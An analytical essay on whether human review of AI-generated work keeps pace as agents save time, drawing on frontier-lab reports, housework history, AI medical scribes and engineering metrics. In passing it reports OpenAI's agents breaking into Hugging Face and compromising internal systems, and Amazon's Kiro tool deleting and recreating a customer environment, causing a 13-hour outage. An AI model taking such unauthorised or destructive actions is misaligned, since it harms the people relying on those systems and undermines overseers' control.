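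Staff seem to spend less time helping one another. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with experiments. One team stopped holding them and used the time to improve its systems. Companies rarely report how they used saved time, but in this case it went into more output.

The change probably suits everyone involved, since an agent can answer at once. But a team that runs help sessions also learns what other people are building and which parts of the system confuse them. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* made a similar point about small favors between colleagues, each of which used to create "a little mutual awareness". Staff at either company could end up knowing less about their colleagues' work even if the company cuts no reviews.

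### Who checks the results

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People can make these decisions without reading the work behind them. For example, a researcher might choose the best of 20 experiments from a chart without knowing that the winning model was accidentally trained on the test questions.

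The people OpenAI interviewed seem to look at some of what agents produce, since they criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". But to measure overall success rates in September, OpenAI used an AI classifier and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which may well be the ones that most need a person to look at them.

At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer, who had the final say, whether to deploy it. How effective this check was depends on whether the engineer looked at the repair itself or only at Claude's account of it.

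Checking can continue after release, as it did with OpenAI's mathematics. On October 6, the company published results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Mathematicians could examine these results because OpenAI had published them, but people outside a company can't check its private training code for mistakes in the same way.

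OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish measurements that bear more directly on oversight. OpenAI's November report covers how researchers spend their time. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out measures of how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, along with a plan to have independent evaluators monitor them. To answer the question about review, such figures would need to separate changes that a person read from changes that a person only approved, and to count monitoring by AI separately.

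### Time for safety work

OpenAI made time for safety work in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a training stage that rewards a model for good results. Between July 20 and August 6, OpenAI used most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models to test safety and security improvements.

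This shows that a company can slow its work to improve its safeguards, at least after a serious incident. It is weaker evidence that a company would do so in an ordinary week. The figures also measure computing power rather than people's hours, and an experiment can run for days without anyone studying the results.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra further because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power going to Astra experiments fell by another 59% the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. This resembles the rebound in saved time.

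Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on capability limits and wait to cross each one until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in Pachocki's, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its later training. The August figures also suggest that if a company stops work on one model and moves the computing power to others, its staff may still have just as much AI output to check.

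## What decides where the time goes, and what has been tried to protect review

Two teams can use the same agent and spend the saved time differently. How they spend it may depend on how much unmet demand they face, since a team with a long list of requested features has an obvious use for a free hour. It may depend on what the employer measures and rewards, or on who controls the hours, since a manager and a worker will often choose differently.

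These explanations are hard to separate in software because a company that sets high output targets usually also has plenty left to build and managers who control the schedule. The differences are easier to see in housework and medicine.

### Housework after the washing machine

In *Time Spent in Housework* (1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared American time-use surveys across four decades. Women without a paid job did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, although many homes had gained electricity, running water and washing machines. Laundry time rose, probably because families owned more clothes and washed them more often.

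The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave another reason in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Machines took over many chores that husbands, children or servants used to do, such as chopping wood and beating carpets, while cooking and cleaning stayed with the housewife. Washing machines also moved laundry into the home for some families that had been sending it out. Agents can similarly shift work from authors to reviewers.

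Demand for clean shirts can't fully explain where the time goes, though. Vanek found that women with paid jobs did only about 26 hours of housework a week. They tended to have smaller families, but a gap that large suggests people adjust their standards to the time they have. Vanek thought women without a paid job spent long hours on housework partly to show that they were contributing as much as a wage earner.

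Later estimates qualify the claim that appliances saved no time. Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* that working-age women's unpaid work at home fell by about 6 hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 hours by 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours over the century. Most of the fall for women came after the main appliances were common, as more women took paid jobs. The machines may have made it possible to do less housework, but women seem to have cut back most when they needed the time for something else.

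### Doctors who no longer write their own notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the doctor checks and signs. Doctors are a useful comparison for programmers because hospital software records how long doctors spend on notes, how much they work after hours and how many patients they see.

Randomized trials have found modest savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two AI scribes or none for two months. Physicians with the Nabla scribe spent 9.5% less time writing notes than those without a scribe, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so regular use might save more. They also reported clinically significant errors "occasionally", so somebody still has to read the drafts.

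UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes another randomized trial, in which 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three waves. They spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less per day on documentation and felt less exhausted, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

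*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a larger study by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, examined what clinicians did with the time. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 1,809 got a scribe, mostly by choice, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one. In the table, "no clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant. The rows overlap because a nurse practitioner can also work in primary care.

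| Clinicians with a scribe | Documentation per 8 patient hours | After-hours record work per 8 patient hours | Visits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 minutes less | No clear change | 0.49 more |
| Attending (fully qualified) physicians | 13.3 minutes less | No clear change | No clear change |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 minutes less | 19.7 minutes less | 1.94 more |
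| Primary care | 26.9 minutes less | No clear change | No clear change |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 minutes less | No clear change | 0.67 more |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 minutes less | No clear change | No clear change |

Suppose a clinician sees patients for 24 hours a week and each visit takes half an hour. The scribe saves 48 minutes of documentation a week, and the extra visits take about 15 of those minutes. So clinicians spent some of the saved time on more output, but probably less than half.

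Unmet demand doesn't explain this pattern well. Patients often wait weeks to see a primary care doctor, and primary care clinicians saved more time than specialists, yet their number of visits did not clearly increase. The data can't rule out an increase of up to 0.8 visits a week. One likely reason is that the time is saved in small pieces. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that the scribe cut documentation time in one emergency department by 28%, but this was only 73 seconds per patient. That is too short for an appointment, so someone has to combine the savings into a new slot, and none of the five health systems required clinicians to do that in return for a scribe.

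Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved about as much documentation time as primary care clinicians, but saw almost two more patients a week. They may have had less control over their schedules, or more gaps to fill. The study didn't examine why.

Clinicians may also have spent some of the saved time checking. Total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes, so Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians moved part of the saved time to other record work, such as reading notes for accuracy or answering patients' messages. But that leaves at most a few minutes a day for all such work, and the researchers didn't measure how clinicians divided those minutes.

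Studies of volunteers report much larger drops in after-hours work. I.M. Matters (2025), a publication of the American College of Physicians, describes a program that 66 of 181 eligible clinicians chose to join. Their after-hours work was 32% above the starting level on day 10 and 42% below it by day 50. *Large Language Models in Surgery* adds that the program combined AI with virtual scribes, and that the clinicians' financial productivity rose by 12.1%. If the virtual scribes were people working remotely, as they usually are, the program added labor as well as AI. Volunteers may also be those who expect to gain the most. In a randomized trial that Rotenstein and colleagues cite, a scribe reduced total time spent on records but not after-hours work, once the researchers excluded outliers.

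Comparison groups matter here for the same reason they do in software. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time per note from 5.3 minutes to 4.8. Nonusers went from 5.0 to 4.7 over the same period, so about 12 seconds of the users' reduction can be attributed to the scribe. Doctors' impressions are no substitute for measurements. In a study of 252 physicians cited in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), 86.5% believed they were spending less time on documentation, but these beliefs had no overall association with the measured change.

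A doctor paid per visit has more reason than a salaried doctor to turn saved minutes into appointments. Comparing the two would be a good test of whether rewards decide where the time goes, but Rotenstein and colleagues did not compare payment systems. They estimated that a scribe raised visit revenue by $167 a month per clinician. The University of California, San Francisco also found that scribe users billed for more work, but it couldn't tell whether they had provided more care or recorded the same care under higher-paying codes.

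### What companies count

Software companies face a similar problem, because the numbers they reward can go up without the product getting better. In *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026), an engineering manager at Meta says that managers now compare engineers' performance partly by how many tokens (the units of text an AI model reads and writes) each one uses. Low use counts against an engineer whose results already look weak. At Uber, engineers who used agents on at least 20 days a month opened 52% more pull requests than those who used AI less, but Orosz notes that Uber's account of its gains didn't mention quality.

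One person Newman and colleagues interviewed thought performance reviews might give more weight to numbers such as three merged pull requests a week. Spending an afternoon working out what a colleague's change does raises neither token use nor the number of merged pull requests. At the company that asked for twice the output, developers delivered it, and the share of changes reviewed by people fell. This fits the idea that developers spend their time on what is rewarded. But the company also put no limit on AI use, so its output might have grown a good deal without a target.

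*Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company rewrote its guidelines for software engineers to give more weight to what they achieve for customers than to how heavily they use AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) contains the memo that explained the change to staff. In it, Amazon's senior engineers call measures such as token use and counts of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" because these are disconnected from what matters. They would rather measure long-term outcomes, but those take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. They also say the flawed measures correlate well with the results they want, and they expect this to continue for some time.

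That correlation may not hold if managers act on it. Suppose careful reviewers do ten reviews a week and careless ones do four. The number of reviews is then a good sign of care. But once managers reward it, a careless reviewer can approve 20 changes unread, and managers can no longer judge care by the number. The memo acknowledges that such measures can do harm when managers use them as targets, and relies on engineers' sense of ownership to prevent it.

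### Who decides what happens to a free hour

Workers can spend saved time on review only if they keep it. Jiang and colleagues attributed part of the longer hours in AI-exposed jobs to workers' weak bargaining power. An employer can also take the saving by cutting staff. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written that efficiency gains from AI would let the company employ fewer people, but he later attributed the October cuts to culture.

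If a team of ten saves a quarter of its time and then loses two or three people, the others have little or no extra time for review. They also have to maintain code that their former colleagues understood best.

Giving workers control over their hours doesn't guarantee more review either. Open-source maintainers largely choose what to work on, yet those who got free access to Copilot moved from reviewing and project management toward writing code. Workers who can choose may prefer writing code to reading someone else's.

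The remaining hours may also be hard to use. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells work-monitoring software. After people adopted AI, their time on email and chat more than doubled, while their time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%. A reviewer whose hour for a difficult change is split into ten-minute pieces between messages may never work out how the change behaves.

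### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues asked developers which remedies for review problems they had used or seen, and which two had helped the most. The table shows seven of the 14 remedies. The last column is the share of developers who put a remedy in their top two, divided by the share who had used or seen it.

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two | Top two, among those who had used or seen it |
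|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% | about 66% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | about 72% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | about 48% |
| Managers reward or encourage review | 27% | 16% | about 59% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | about 61% |
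| Managers assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | about 35% |
| The company offers review training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | about 83% |

Newman and colleagues rank the remedies by the third column. This favors common remedies, because people could choose only from those they knew. Among people who had come across each remedy, training did best. But only about 80 people had experience of it, and someone who had seen just two remedies could name both.

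All of these figures measure opinions about usefulness. Newman and colleagues didn't measure whether any remedy reduced faults, shortened the queue or improved anyone's understanding, and they caution that "Reported helpfulness of strategies is not demonstrated effectiveness". They also asked people about their problems as reviewers, and reviewers have an obvious reason to like remedies that move work to authors, even though self-review, for example, might take an author 40 minutes to save a reviewer 20.

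A better reason for self-review than convenience is that it leaves colleagues fewer changes to review. In the earlier settings-page example, the author spent only half an hour on a change worth an hour and left the reviewing to a colleague. If the author also has to spend half an hour reading the agent's work, the change takes as much of the author's time as it is worth, and some authors will decide not to make such changes.

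Self-review works only if authors read the code. The survey described it as something people could do by hand or with an AI review tool, and an author who only runs the tool may not have read anything. One engineering manager asks everyone on the team to run an AI reviewer before submitting a change, then runs it again to see whether they did, but this doesn't check whether the author understands the change.

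Stating the intent behind a change takes little effort and addresses a gap, since reviewers said that missing reasoning was about as common as before AI. The same interviewee asks the team to submit each change with a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it. An agent can write a convincing plan, so the plan helps most if the author can defend it.

Reviewers gave a surprisingly low rating to assigning more people or hours, the remedy that would most directly add capacity. Yet in the survey question about how they managed their own attention, setting aside more time for review tied for first, although the margins of error overlap with those of most other answers. Perhaps reviewers value extra hours only when their other work is reduced. One interviewee said developers kept asking, "When do I do my own work?" If a manager assigns four more hours of review but expects just as much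 code, the reviewer will probably work late or skim.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened human review after a series of outages on its retail site. The newspaper, as quoted by Orosz, described a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president, said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

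Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false in a statement, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. CNBC, which obtained internal documents, reported a narrower plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the store, according to Roytburg. The widely repeated story that Amazon now requires senior sign-off is not established, though some managers may have asked for more scrutiny without making it a company rule.

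The cause of the outages is also in dispute. Four serious incidents hit the site in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. According to the Financial Times, a document prepared for a meeting about them originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference beforehand. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

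If Amazon is right, senior sign-off on code would have been a poorly suited remedy. A senior engineer might have spotted the bad advice, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date. Correcting the wiki would protect everyone who relied on it, including people whose work never reaches a senior reviewer. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance.

Sign-off might have helped more in an earlier incident at Amazon's cloud business, which the Financial Times reported. In December 2025, engineers let an AI coding tool called Kiro make changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Anyone asked to approve that step would probably have refused.

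None of these accounts gives figures on whether outages became rarer afterwards. A sign-off rule would also have taken a lot of senior engineers' time and, like the OWASP and Debian rules, would not have freed up that time. If one senior engineer answers for five junior colleagues who each make ten AI-assisted changes a week, the senior engineer has 50 changes to sign off. At 20 minutes each, that takes almost 17 hours a week.

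### When there are more changes than hours

If a team's five reviewers each have 8 hours a week for review, they have 40 hours in total, enough to review 60 changes at 40 minutes each. If agents raise the number of changes to 120 a week, the team has to double its review hours, halve the time per change, or choose which half people read.

A team that uses AI may well have enough time to review everything. Suppose AI cuts the writing time per change from 3 hours to half an hour, as it did for the earlier team. Before AI, 60 changes took 180 hours to write and 40 to review, or 220 in total. With AI, 120 changes take 60 hours to write and 80 to review, or 140. The team could double its output, review every change as carefully as before and still have 80 hours left. If it halves the review time per change instead, that is because people spent the saved hours on something else or the employer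 took them away.

A team that can't get the additional hours can sort changes by risk. To compare the choices, suppose 24 of the 120 changes affect payments, passwords or customers' data, and a fault in one of them takes 100 hours to repair. A fault in any of the other 96 takes 5 hours. Also suppose that one in ten changes of either kind has a fault, and that a 40-minute review catches 60% of faults while a 20-minute review catches 40%.

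| What people read | Review hours | Expected repair hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 288 |
| Every change, for 40 minutes | 80 | 115 |
| Every change, for 20 minutes | 40 | 173 |
| A random half, for 40 minutes | 40 | 202 |
| All 24 risky changes and 36 others, for 40 minutes | 40 | 133 |
| The same, but 6 risky changes look routine | 40 | 153 |
| The same, but 12 risky changes look routine | 40 | 171 |

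Extra review time is less useful to a team that already sorts its changes by risk. For a team that reads a random half of its changes, another 40 hours of review would save 86 hours of repairs, which is clearly worth it. For a team that already reads all the risky changes, the same 40 hours would go to routine ones and save only 18 hours of repairs. If these numbers are about right, that team has better uses for the time, unless someone needs to read the routine changes to learn about them.

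The benefit of sorting changes by risk depends on judging the risk correctly. In the last two rows of the table, the team reads every change it recognizes as risky, then fills the rest of its 40 hours with a random selection of the others. When it misjudges half of the risky changes, it does about as well as a team that gives every change 20 minutes.

Sorting by something misleading is much worse. Suppose the team treats long changes as risky and reads the 60 longest. Deleting the two-second pause from the payment system is risky but takes only one line. If all 24 risky changes are that short, nobody reads any of them, and the expected repair time is 270 hours, barely less than with no review. Authors can also make a change look routine by splitting it up or letting an agent describe it as a cleanup.

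Reading a random selection of the changes labeled routine helps a team find out when its sorting is wrong. When 6 risky changes look routine, the selection should contain two or three of them each week, giving reviewers a good chance to notice and correct the pattern. A team that reads only the changes it has labeled risky won't find the error until something breaks.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 36% of developers said they assessed risk to decide how much attention a change should get. This keeps working only if they have some time to spare. If a fifth of changes stay risky and the total reaches 300 a week, the 60 risky changes fill all 40 of the team's review hours, leaving no time for random checks of the other 240, which go unread.
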